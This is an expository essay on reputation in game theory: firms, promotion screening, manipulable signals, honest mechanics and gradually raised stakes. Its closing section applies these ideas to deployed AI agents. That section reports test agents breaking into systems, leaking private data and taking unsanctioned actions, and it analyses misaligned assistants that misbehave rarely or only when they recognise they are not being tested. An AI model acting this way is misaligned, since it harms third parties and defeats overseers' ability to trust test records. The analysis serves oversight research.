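The theorem is consistent with the payoff guarantee because the guarantee concerns the firm's average payoff as seen from the first day. Suppose a firm earns 2 per period until it loses its reputation and 1 per period afterward. To average at least 1.9, it must keep its reputation for about 230 periods at a discount factor of 0.99, 2,300 at 0.999 and 23,000 at 0.9999. A more patient firm must therefore keep its reputation for longer, but still only for a finite time.

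The doubt about the firm's type is valuable to it at the start. If p is the chance of a good meal after high effort and q the chance after low effort, a patient firm that everyone knows to be normal can earn at most

2 − (1 − p) / (p − q),

which is about 1.83 here. If customers give the commitment type a small probability, the firm can count on nearly 2. It gradually uses up this advantage, and play approaches an equilibrium of the game without hidden types.

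Cripps and colleagues show that in some equilibria a normal firm almost certainly ends up shirking in every period while customers buy the cheap product. Customers who arrive this late get 1 instead of 3, even though the firm served good meals to earlier ones. One reason Cripps and colleagues give for studying the long run is that an outsider may not know how old a relationship is.

A reputation can last if something keeps renewing other people's doubt about the player's type. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001, in which a firm is either normal or too inept to make an effort, and its type is occasionally redrawn. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a normal firm always works hard. For example, suppose a restaurant's type has a 5% chance of being redrawn each period, and half of the redraws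 produce a normal firm. Customers' belief that the restaurant is normal can then never exceed 97.5%, and at that level a bad meal lowers it to 83%. Without redraws, the belief could rise to 99.99%, where a bad meal would lower it only to 99.93%, so the restaurant could safely stop making an effort.

A changing state can also preserve the incentive to work. In Bohren's *Stochastic Games in Continuous Time* (2014), a firm's effort has a lasting effect on the quality of its product, which customers can see. Even without a hidden type, the firm can have a permanent reason to work, because neglect today reduces what it can earn later.

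When customers learn about a firm's quality only from occasional news, the firm's incentive to invest depends on the kind of news. Wolitzky summarises a 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which quality depends on past investment. When the only news is breakthroughs that prove high quality, a firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high, so its reputation keeps rising and falling. When the only news is breakdowns that prove low quality, a firm with a high reputation keeps investing to protect it, but a firm that suffers a breakdown stops investing for good.

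### Promotion: partly successful screening

*Reputation and Screening in a Noisy Environment with Irreversible Actions* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2019) studies a principal who, in each period, either waits or stops the game for good. While she waits, an agent of unknown type acts, and she sees a result that may be noisy. She alone decides when the game ends, whereas in Luo's game both players' actions affected the chance of exit.

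In their first example, an employer can promote a worker permanently. A diligent worker, the commitment type, always works hard. A normal worker prefers to slack but would like to be promoted. Payoffs accrue each period, and those from a promotion last forever.

| | Normal worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion, worker slacks | 1 | 0 |
| No promotion, worker works hard | 0 | 1 |
| Promotion of a normal worker | 2 | −1 |
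| Promotion of a diligent worker | (no choice to make) | 2 |

Let m be the probability that the worker is diligent. If both types worked hard, the employer would get 1 by waiting and 2m − (1 − m) by promoting, so she would promote if m was above 2/3.

Ekmekci and Maestri solve the game as both players become patient with a common discount factor. All Nash equilibria then lead to the same payoffs, even though equal patience caused problems for the durable-goods seller. One reason is that the employer and a normal worker always disagree about promotion. Once she knows that he is normal, she will never promote him and he will always slack, so there are no better or worse equilibria to use as rewards and punishments.

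If m starts above 2/3, the employer promotes almost immediately and learns nothing useful. If it starts below 2/3, a normal worker randomises at the beginning between slacking openly and imitating a diligent one. He imitates with probability

½ × m / (1 − m),

which is just low enough that a worker who seems diligent really is diligent with probability 2/3.

Suppose m is 40%. A normal worker then imitates with probability 1/3, so out of 100 workers, 40 are diligent, 20 pretend to be and 40 slack. The employer delays promoting the 60 who seem diligent but eventually promotes them all.

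| Initial chance that the worker is diligent | Chance that a normal worker is promoted | Employer's average payoff | Her payoff if she knew his type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 33% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 75% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Below the threshold, screening gives the employer three quarters of what she would earn if she knew the worker's type. Promoting at once would give her only 0.2 when m is 40%.

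A normal worker gains nothing from imitation in these cases. Slacking forever gives him 1. Imitation also gives him 1, because he earns 0 until he is promoted, and the promotion, worth 2, comes late enough for discounting to halve its value. This corresponds to a fixed wait of about 69 periods at a discount factor of 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Every normal worker would imitate if promotion came sooner, and the employer would then no longer want to promote. If it came later, none would imitate, so she would promote anyone who seemed diligent without delay. Diligent workers wait just as long as imitators. Above the threshold, a normal worker gains from the employer's doubt, since he gets 2 instead of 1.

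This reputation forms almost at once. A normal worker effectively decides at the start whether to imitate, and the employer's belief then stays near 0 or 2/3 for nearly all the time that affects payoffs.

### Demotion: watching without learning

In the second example, the employer's irreversible option is to demote the worker. Demotion gives a normal worker −1. It gives the employer 2 if the worker is normal and −1 if he is diligent. Everything else is as before. If both types worked hard, the employer would get 1 by waiting and 2(1 − m) − m by demoting, so she would wait if m was above 1/3.

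If m starts below 1/3, the employer demotes the worker almost immediately. If it starts above 1/3, a normal worker works hard for a very long time to keep his job. He earns 0 instead of −1, so he gains 1 per period by imitating the other type. The employer earns 1, as she would if she saw no results and both types always worked hard. If she knew his type, she would earn 1.5 at m = 50%, because she could demote the normal worker at once.

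This could go on forever if the employer saw the worker's effort exactly, but not if she sees only noisy results. By Cripps and colleagues' reasoning, a worker whom no single bad result could harm would start to slack, so a normal worker must reveal something about himself over time. Ekmekci and Maestri prove that the employer eventually demotes every normal worker, when her belief has fallen to about 1/3.

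A diligent worker can also have enough bad luck for her belief to fall that far. As the players become more patient, the probability of this approaches (1 − m) / (2m). If m starts at 50%, she eventually demotes half of the diligent workers, and if it starts at 90%, she still demotes about one in eighteen. These demotions come so late that they have little effect on payoffs at the start, but they matter a great deal to a worker who loses his job after a long and honest career.

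Ekmekci and Maestri find that screening is ineffective when an employer can both promote diligent workers and demote normal ones, although having both options might be expected to help her learn more. A normal worker who reveals himself now faces demotion, so slacking openly is no longer safe for him.

### Paying for good numbers

In these examples, the results depend on the effort that the employer values. A startup that reports its user numbers to an investor, by contrast, may be able to raise them without improving the business. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) cites ride-sharing companies that could inflate their user numbers through special promotions, and the investigations of Theranos and Luckin Coffee over fabricated data.

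In Ekmekci and colleagues' model, a viable startup's performance fluctuates around a positive trend, while an unviable startup has no trend but can pay to imitate one. The investor's payoff depends on whether the startup is viable, not on its reported performance. She can withdraw only at random times, and withdrawal is irreversible. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the model has a unique Markov equilibrium of the smooth kind they consider. In it, the investor withdraws at the first opportunity that arrives when the startup's reputation, her belief that it is viable, is below a cutoff.

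An unviable startup manipulates its numbers only if it cares enough about the future, and then only at intermediate reputations. When its reputation is very good, its funding is safe, and when its reputation is very bad, withdrawal is so likely that manipulation isn't worth the effort. Manipulation peaks at the investor's cutoff, where a small change in the investor's belief makes the most difference.

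In one numerical case, the investor gains 1 by dropping an unviable startup and loses 1 by dropping a viable one. If she could learn nothing more, she would withdraw once the startup's reputation fell below 50%. Because further reports are valuable, she waits until it falls below about 43.5%. An unviable startup starts to manipulate when its reputation falls below about 80% and gives up when it reaches about 37%. As reputation falls from 80% to the investor's cutoff, expected performance first declines, then rises to a peak just as she becomes ready to leave. The model therefore predicts impressive growth shortly before investors pull out, and suspicion can grow for some time while the numbers are good.

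A more precise measure can leave the investor worse off. If she can withdraw often enough, an unviable startup facing a very precise measure must imitate a viable one almost constantly to avoid being found out quickly. The investor expects this and disregards the numbers. As the noise disappears, her payoff falls to what it would be without any reports, and she does better with a moderately noisy measure. Delays in her decisions can also help her, because they give the startup less reason to manipulate the numbers.

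Similarly, the reports lose all their value to the investor when both sides become patient at the same rate, or when the startup becomes patient faster. She would like to encourage the startup to reveal more by promising not to use future reports against it, but she can't commit to this.

### An honest mechanic whom nobody hires

In all these cases, the informed player improves its reputation by doing, or at least appearing to do, something the other side would like. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a game in which the informed player has to do something harmful to improve its reputation, and the concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade.

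A mechanic serves a new motorist in each period. The car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. Wolitzky works through the case in which a normal mechanic shares the motorist's payoffs and is therefore inclined to be honest. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has made but not what the cars needed.

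Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2. She can also stay away and get 0.

| What the mechanic does | Motorist's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always makes the right repair | 1 |
| Always replaces the engine | −0.5 |
| Always does a tune-up | −0.5 |
| Always makes the wrong repair | −2 |

If a motorist knew that the mechanic was normal, she would hire him and both would get a payoff of 1. Now suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that he is bad. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, so a single tune-up proves that he isn't bad. An honest mechanic replaces it half the time, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad.

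| Engines replaced in a row | Belief that the mechanic is bad, if a normal one is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 8 | 72% |

A motorist expects to lose by hiring the mechanic if the chance that he is bad is above 2/3. After eight engine replacements in a row, the chance is above that level, so nobody hires him again. On its own, this would be a minor problem, because an honest mechanic has only a 1 in 256 chance that his first eight cars all need new engines.

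But consider a normal mechanic who has replaced seven engines and now sees a car that needs an eighth. If he replaces it, he gets 1 today and nothing afterwards. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he gets −2 today, but he proves that he isn't bad and can expect 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, he prefers the tune-up if

−2(1 − δ) + δ > 1 − δ, or δ > 3/4.

The eighth motorist foresees that a patient normal mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever her car needs. She expects −0.5 from either, so she stays away. So the mechanic's career already ends after seven engine replacements. A normal mechanic who has replaced six engines then has the same incentive to do only tune-ups, and the next motorist stays away from him too. By the same reasoning, even the first motorist stays away, although the mechanic is 99% likely to share her interests.

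The mechanic's patience causes the failure here. If his discount factor were below 3/4, proving his honesty wouldn't be worth a bad repair today, so he would make the right repairs and motorists could safely hire him. The chain store benefited from a small doubt about its type, but the mechanic would do well if motorists were certain of his.

The argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic whom they know to be normal. Without this assumption, the mechanic may get some work in equilibrium, but Wolitzky reports that his payoff still shrinks to zero as he becomes more patient.

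The limit on surprises doesn't help the mechanic either, because when a motorist stays away, there is no repair for others to see. Like the buyer who kept her old system, motorists prevent the only situation in which they could learn. Nothing physical stops a later motorist from hiring him, but the belief that keeps them all away never changes, so it works like an absorbing state.

Ely and Välimäki also show that such losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A fleet owner, for example, benefits later from what she learns about the mechanic today, but a motorist who needs only one repair has no reason to accept a loss to gain information that will help others.

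### When reputation does harm

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the features of the mechanic's game that produce this result. The short-lived players must be able to stay away, and staying away must hide what the informed player would have done. They take part only if they think a "friendly" action, such as honest repair, is likely enough.

Every friendly action must sometimes produce a signal that looks bad, as when an honest mechanic replaces an engine because the car needs a new one. There must also be an unfriendly action that makes the bad signal less likely, such as giving every car a tune-up. Ely and colleagues call this a temptation. Finally, the short-lived players must assign some probability to a bad type and not too much to types committed to friendly actions.

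These conditions fit many kinds of expert advice, and Ely and colleagues mention doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund. A doctor who often recommends surgery may look like one who recommends it to everybody, so a good doctor may avoid an operation that a patient needs. This effect persists even if later patients learn how earlier treatments turned out, as long as that information is less than perfectly accurate.

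Their last condition raises the question of whether the market could be rescued by unconditionally honest mechanics, commitment types that make the right repair even when it hurts their reputation. In the example, if more than a third of mechanics were of this kind, motorists would always be willing to hire. A smaller share may be enough, depending on how common bad mechanics are. But when both types are rare, the honest type must be many times more likely than the bad one, and the required ratio grows without limit as both probabilities approach zero. A tiny chance of the honest type doesn't help, because a normal mechanic who has replaced too many engines still has to distinguish himself from the bad type.

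Advice can become useless in a similar way even if nobody stays away. Wolitzky describes Morris's 2001 model, in which an adviser who may be biased towards one recommendation advises the same person twice. If the second occasion matters much more than the first, even an unbiased adviser will at first say whatever makes him look unbiased. In the only equilibrium, his first recommendation therefore contains no information.

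### Records that a player can edit

The mechanic couldn't change the record of his repairs, but a seller who can delete bad reviews has another way to protect a reputation. Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) and *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) are about records that depend on the players' choices. The following calculation, which is not from either paper, shows roughly how much damage deletion can do.

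Suppose 99% of new firms are honest, meaning they always work hard and never delete anything. The other 1% are opportunists, who can delete any entry from their record for free. Customers see the entries that remain but not the age of the firm. If they trust every firm with, say, 20 good entries, an opportunist can work hard 20 times, then shirk in every later period and delete the resulting entries, so that its record stays at 20 good entries.

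An honest firm adds another good entry every period, so it has exactly 20 entries for only one period. If firms survive for L periods on average, an opportunist that reaches 20 entries stays there for L periods on average. The share of honest firms among all firms with exactly 20 entries is therefore 99 / (99 + L).

| Average life of a firm, in periods | Honest share among firms with exactly 20 entries |
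|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Customers who buy the expensive product only if high effort is at least 50% likely would not buy it from these firms once the average life was 100 periods or more. Requiring 200 entries instead of 20 wouldn't help if opportunists then stopped at 200, because the share doesn't depend on the number required. A higher requirement would help only if some opportunists kept working hard beyond it, so that fewer of them were waiting at any one length. Knowing each firm's age would also protect customers, since a firm with only 20 entries after 500 periods of trading must have deleted the rest.

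## Raising the stakes step by step

A customer who checks a firm's last 20 entries is deciding whether to make one more purchase of the same size. Often, people can also choose how much to entrust. A bank can make a small loan before a large one, and a manufacturer can order one part from a new supplier before ordering the whole engine. The amount at stake is then a state that the uninformed player partly controls. Small amounts limit her loss from a betrayal, but the informed player may be building a good record on them only because he is waiting for a large one.

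### An informant who may be an enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled an agent who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. He can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. An enemy can do this too, until he gains more by exploiting his reputation than by keeping it.

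This version of Sobel's model is simplified and uses different numbers. In each of three periods, an informant tells an investor which of many projects will succeed. If she acts on his report, she gains the stake x when it is true and loses x when it is false. If she ignores it, she gets 0. The informant is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose payoffs are the opposite of hers. An enemy therefore loses x when she acts on a true report and gains x when she acts on a false one. She always finds out afterwards whether the report was true. One lie proves that he is an enemy, and she ignores him from then on. Neither of them discounts the future.

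Suppose the investor believes him. An enemy who lies now earns the present stake. If he tells the truth now and lies next time, he loses the present stake and gains the next one. Waiting is better if

−x(now) + x(next) > x(now), or x(next) > 2 × x(now).

A trusted enemy tells the truth as long as the stakes more than double each time, and lies once they don't. How much a true report should count therefore depends on the stakes that follow it.

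| Stakes | Belief that he is a friend at the start | After one true report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 20% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

When the stakes rise slowly, an enemy lies at once, so a single true report shows the investor that she is not dealing with an enemy. When the stakes triple at each step, an enemy whom she trusts from the start tells the truth twice. She therefore learns nothing from two true reports, and she risks 9 with the same 60% belief she had when she risked 1.

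An investor who starts at 20% learns more, because an enemy can't be sure that she will still listen when the stake is 9. In equilibrium, the enemy lies with probability 1/4 in the first period, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third. She acts on every first report, two thirds of second reports and four ninths of third reports, which keeps him indifferent between lying and telling the truth in the first two periods. In the second period, for example, a lie earns him 2 on average, while the truth costs him 2 and leaves him a last lie worth 4. A truthful report raises her belief by 5 percentage points after the smallest stake, and another raises it by 25 after the next.

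The doubling rule assumes that an enemy would rather be ignored than tell the truth and be believed. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) study a case in which he would rather behave well than be passed over. A board fills a post for five periods, and there is a 1/3 chance that the abler candidate shares its aims. If he doesn't, he gets 3 per period from holding the post and following his own policy, 2 from holding it and following the board's, and at most 1 without it. Although the stakes never rise, he follows the board's policy for three periods, randomises in the fourth and follows his own in the fifth, because he would rather hold the post on the board's terms than lose it.

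### How fast the stakes can rise

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who are unsure of each other. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In a 2002 companion paper, Watson found that partners generally start small, that untrustworthy ones soon reveal themselves, and that two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first.

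The speed is easiest to derive when only one side has a hidden type. Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, an exploratory draft, supposes that the uninformed player announces a schedule of stakes in advance, each a share of full scale, and ends the relationship after any betrayal. At full scale, a deceiver loses 1 in each period in which he behaves well and gains B from his one betrayal. If the share is ρ now and ρ′ next period, and his discount factor is δ, he compares

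- betraying now, worth ρB;
- behaving well now and betraying next period, worth −ρ + δρ′B.

He is indifferent when

ρ′ / ρ = (B + 1) / (δB).

He waits if the stakes grow faster than this limit, but betrays at once, while there is little to take, if they grow more slowly. With B = 1 and no discounting, the limit is doubling, as in the informant's case.

The numbers in the next example aren't from the draft. Half of all partners are honest and the rest are deceivers with B = 1. At full scale, an honest partner gives the uninformed player 1 per period, and a betrayal loses her 10. Everyone's discount factor is 0.9, so the stakes can grow by a factor of up to about 2.2 per period. As in Kreps, the assumption is that an indifferent deceiver does what is best for the uninformed player.

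| Stakes, as a share of full scale | When a deceiver betrays | Her expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% from the start | at once | 0 |
| 1%, then 100% | in the second period | 0.01 |
| 45%, then 100% | at once | 2.5 |
| 9%, 20%, 45%, then 100% | at once | 3.5 |
| She knows her partner's type | (she never deals with a deceiver) | 5 |

The 1% trial is almost useless because a deceiver will pass it to reach the full stake one period later. A trial at 45% is a real test, but it puts nearly half the full stake at risk. Three smaller steps are best here because the benefit of a fourth would not make up for the added delay in reaching full cooperation.

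Starting lower also helps a player who expects few partners to be honest. If only 5% are honest, she would lose 9 on average by starting at full scale, but gain about 0.23 by raising the stakes in seven steps from below 0.4% of full scale. Each extra step cuts the stake at the moment of betrayal by more than half and delays full cooperation by only one period, so some schedule is profitable for any positive share of honest partners.

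The calculation requires her to know how much a deceiver wants the prize. If B is 10, the stakes can grow by only 22% per period, and a schedule that more than doubles them makes it worthwhile for him to wait. Kreps's analysis of several kinds of deceiver implies that any given schedule exposes only the deceivers with less to gain. If half the deceivers in the example have a B of 10, the same three steps remove only the other half. A third of the partners who reach full scale are then deceivers, and the schedule is worth 2.1 instead of 3.5.

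### Keeping to the slow schedule

Once a partner has behaved well at 9%, the uninformed player in the example is certain that he is honest. She would gain by moving straight to 100%, and he would gladly agree. But if a deceiver expects this, he gets 0.09 from betraying her now and −0.09 + 0.9 = 0.81 from waiting one period. So he waits, and good behavior in the first period no longer shows that a partner is honest. The schedule works only if she can commit to raising the stakes slowly even after she is certain of his honesty. Kreps suggests that an employer who deals with many people might keep to the announced steps to protect her own reputation.

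Watson's 1999 article examines partners who can renegotiate. In the only equilibrium that meets its strong renegotiation condition, the partners start small. Unlike in the best equilibria of the 2002 paper, some deceivers don't reveal themselves quickly. The example suggests this is because both partners would want to skip the remaining steps if one small step removed all doubt, so a slow path can survive renegotiation only if some doubt remains along the way.

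In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find a case in which exposing a biased player quickly isn't even desirable. An adviser reports the facts to a decision maker who may be biased, and either of them can set the importance of each decision. The adviser gains from sharing information even with a biased decision maker, so he doesn't want to expose her and then stop reporting. In the best equilibrium for both, the stakes keep a biased decision maker indifferent in each period, and she randomises. If her reputation grew faster, she would be behaving too badly now for him to tell the truth, and if it grew more slowly, he would stop telling the truth later. When the possible bias is larger, the stakes start smaller and grow faster, because only a more valuable future will keep her from acting on it.

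So raising the stakes slowly makes a deceiver reveal himself, while raising them quickly makes him behave well for longer. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) reports an experiment in which players could divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that some people cooperate if they think their opponent is likely enough to do so. To make use of such people, players should set larger stakes in the second round than in the first, but not much larger. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports online experiments that compared equal stakes with stakes that rose at three different speeds. Principals earned more when the stakes started small.

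### When cooperation can't be reduced

All these schedules rely on the power to stop, which Lockwood and Thomas (2002) remove in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*. Two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Each player's cooperation lowers his own payoff and raises the other's. Disarmament is an example, since destroyed weapons may be hard to rebuild. Neither player has a hidden type.

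In an ordinary repeated game, patient players can cooperate fully from the start because each can withdraw cooperation if the other cheats. When cooperation is irreversible, a player can punish only by refusing to increase it further. This threat can't deter a player who has already received all the cooperation the other will give, so there must always be another increase to come. Lockwood and Thomas prove that in any symmetric equilibrium with some cooperation, the level of cooperation keeps rising but never reaches its limit.

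Whether that limit is the efficient level depends on how the benefits taper off. In one of their examples, a player at level c whose partner is at level d gets d − c²/2 per period, so it is best for both to be at 1. Suppose both are near level c and each raises his level by a small amount s. This costs a player about c × s in every period from now on. His reward is the other's next increase, s′, which begins one period later and is therefore worth δs′. He goes along only if

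s′ ≥ (c / δ) × s.

When c is below δ, the steps can shrink and cooperation can level off. When c is above δ, each step would have to be bigger than the last, and cooperation would overshoot the efficient level. The best path therefore approaches δ rather than 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, it starts at 0.40, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 and rises slowly towards 0.8.

More generally, the best path stops short of the efficient level whenever payoffs change smoothly around that level. Close to it, going further adds very little to the players' joint payoff, but a player still gains noticeably by holding back.

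The path can approach full cooperation if each contribution adds the same benefit up to the efficient level and nothing beyond it. Suppose two people pay for a project, and each unit contributed is worth 0.75 to each of them. By Lockwood and Thomas's formula, they contribute nothing if the discount factor is 1/3 or below. At 0.9, their total contributions reach 63% of the efficient level in the first period, then 86%, 95% and 98% in the next three.

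In both cases, the loss disappears as the players become patient, but it can persist if payoffs jump at the efficient level. In another of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player benefits only from the other's cooperation, and this benefit jumps from almost 1 to 2 when the other's level reaches 1. A player who takes that last step gains nothing from it, and nobody can promise him a further reward. So neither player ever takes it, however patient they are, and average payoffs approach 0.5, whereas full cooperation would give 1.5.

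Irreversibility can also support cooperation if it increases what a player would lose by cheating. Chisik (1998) models countries whose producers specialise and build capacity for a particular trading partner. As this capacity accumulates, a country would lose more by breaking the agreement, so the countries can sustain lower and lower tariffs.

### The deceiver who waits

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, the steps are small because a player can't take back what he has given. The steps don't test the players' motives, which both players already know. If one player may be a deceiver, irreversibility also makes small steps weaker tests of his motives, because he can forever exploit whatever he holds.

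The calculations below extend Kreps's setting and aren't from the literature. Suppose the uninformed player can stop increasing a deceiver's share but can't withdraw it. A betrayal with B = 1 then earns him his share in every later period too, so it is worth 1 / (1 − δ) times as much as it would be if she could withdraw the share. At a discount factor of 0.99, he behaves like a deceiver with B = 100, and the stakes can grow by only 2% per period instead of doubling. The table shows how long the stakes take to grow from 1% to full scale without giving him a reason to wait. It also shows the weight of the full-scale periods in the uninformed player's total payoff if she is as patient as he is.

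| Discount factor | Periods if she can withdraw | Weight left | Periods if she can't withdraw | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 53% | 23 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 7 | 93% | 231 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 99% | 2,303 | 10% |

Patience solves the problem if she can withdraw. If she can't, the time she needs grows as fast as the two players' patience, as it did for the buyers of the durable good. The smaller stakes along the way nearly double her payoff, but she still loses about four fifths of what full cooperation from the start would have brought.

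Often the last step can't be divided. A company can give a manager small budgets, but it can't give him part of the authority to sign for the whole company. Suppose B is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the company could revoke his signing authority after one abuse, a deceiver would reveal himself on a trial budget of at least 45% of full scale. If the company can never revoke it, behaving well for one more period earns him a prize worth 9 today, while abusing even a full-scale trial would gain him only 1, so he passes every trial.

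The test works again if the company has a large enough chance of undoing the last step. Suppose the company regains control with a fixed probability in each period after an abuse. A full-scale trial then leads the deceiver to reveal itself if that probability is at least 39%, or at least 49% when the discount factor is 0.99.

The deceiver's patience matters most when he loses nothing by behaving well. The stakes can then grow by a factor of at most 1/δ per period, where δ is his discount factor. Suppose the uninformed player has a discount factor of 0.99 and starts at 1% of full scale. If the deceiver's discount factor is 0.5, he still reveals himself when the stakes double each period, so she can reach full scale in seven periods and lose only 7% of the value of full cooperation. If his discount factor is also 0.99, the stakes can rise by only 1% per period. Reaching full scale then takes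 459 periods, which leaves about 1% of that value. She would do better to design trials that leave a deceiver worse off for passing them, for instance by asking for work that only an honest partner would be glad to do.

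## Deployed AI agents with a good record

Companies that use AI agents often raise the stakes in steps too. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. A company might first let an agent draft replies to customers, then send them, then approve refunds. After a few months without trouble, the next step looks safe, but whether it is safe depends partly on how closely the agent resembles the informed players of the earlier cases, and partly on what irreversible actions the new permission would allow.

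### Who plays which part

The informed player here is the agent, or sometimes the company that developed it. The uninformed player is the deployer, who sets the agent's permissions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses similar roles. An agent may have private information about its objective, abilities and beliefs, while a designer can restrict its access to tools, communication channels and transactions. The agent's actions can change the rules it faces later.

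Several recent papers model parts of this relationship as a game. Treating it as a stochastic game with irreversible actions is an extension that doesn't come from those papers. The state would include the agent's permissions and everything its actions have changed in the world.

| Change of state | Who can cause it | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets wider permissions | The deployer | Yes, while the deployer still controls the accounts |
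| Private data become public | The agent, the deployer or an intruder | No |
| Other people install faulty code that the agent published | The agent and those who install it | Only in part |
| A model's weights become public | The developer or a thief | No |

(The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy can run it.)

The deployer has only partial control, because it can withdraw a permission but can't retrieve what the agent has already sent out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The informed player in the general theorem benefited from his opponent's weak control, because the opponent couldn't block him, but weak control leaves a deployer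 with less protection.

Deciding how much information to give an AI is hard even when the state doesn't change. In Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer makes this decision without knowing whether the AI is aligned (pursues her aims), so she can't give more to an aligned AI than to a misaligned one. For example, suppose extra information gains her 10 if the AI is aligned and loses her 90 if it is misaligned. She should then provide the information only if she thinks the chance of misalignment is below 10%. A good record is useful to her if it lowers her estimate of that chance.

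### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed 300 tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent and the agent fails each with the same probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The record therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but at that rate an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could still fail about ten times a day.

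| Tasks without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 1,000 days |

The true failure rate may well be zero, but a deployer deciding whether to allow an irreversible action has to consider these upper limits. If one failure would do 10,000 times as much harm as a success does good, the failure rate must be below 0.01%, and establishing that takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. The firm's customers bought the expensive product at 50% or 90% confidence because they risked only the price of one purchase.

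The agent's past tasks must also be of the same kind as its future ones. Thirty thousand correct replies to customers don't put an upper bound on how often the agent would misuse a company's bank account, because it had no access to the account when it wrote them.

The assumption that failures are independent is often the weakest one. A thousand copies of one model may all fail on the same day, for instance after reading the same misleading instruction. If they always failed together, 300 days of 1,000 tasks each without a failure would count as only 300 observations, and would still be compatible with a 1% chance each day that all 1,000 tasks fail.

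The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published unusually complete figures on an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
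|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 44 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6.6% by the formula above, and they combine five models. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI warns against generalising. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions were unlike those of a public product.

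A record can also look clean because nobody has examined it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The 1% limit holds only if someone would have noticed every failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, the limit from the same 300 clean tasks rises to about 10%.

### Tests that the agent may recognise

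Much of an agent's record comes from tests before release. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what those tests prove under different assumptions. In one example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no misbehaviour, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would prefer to write code with security holes once it is in use.

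In the simplest case, a misaligned assistant misbehaves in 1% of tasks, in both tests and real use. Tests would almost certainly catch it, so a clean record is very reassuring. A strategic assistant would instead choose how often to misbehave. If it can't tell tests from real use, it must weigh the gain from each security hole against the risk of never being deployed. Kovařík and colleagues find that it does best to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, assuming it gains nothing from good behaviour. If it can recognise every test, it behaves well in all of them.

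The beliefs in the third column follow from their numbers by Bayes' rule.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes all the tests | Belief that it is misaligned after a clean record | Security holes in 10,000 uses, if it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Strategic, recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

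When the assistant can't recognise tests, running 10,000 of them instead of 1,000 reduces the expected number of holes from ten to one. But the chance of catching the assistant barely changes, because it adapts by misbehaving less often.

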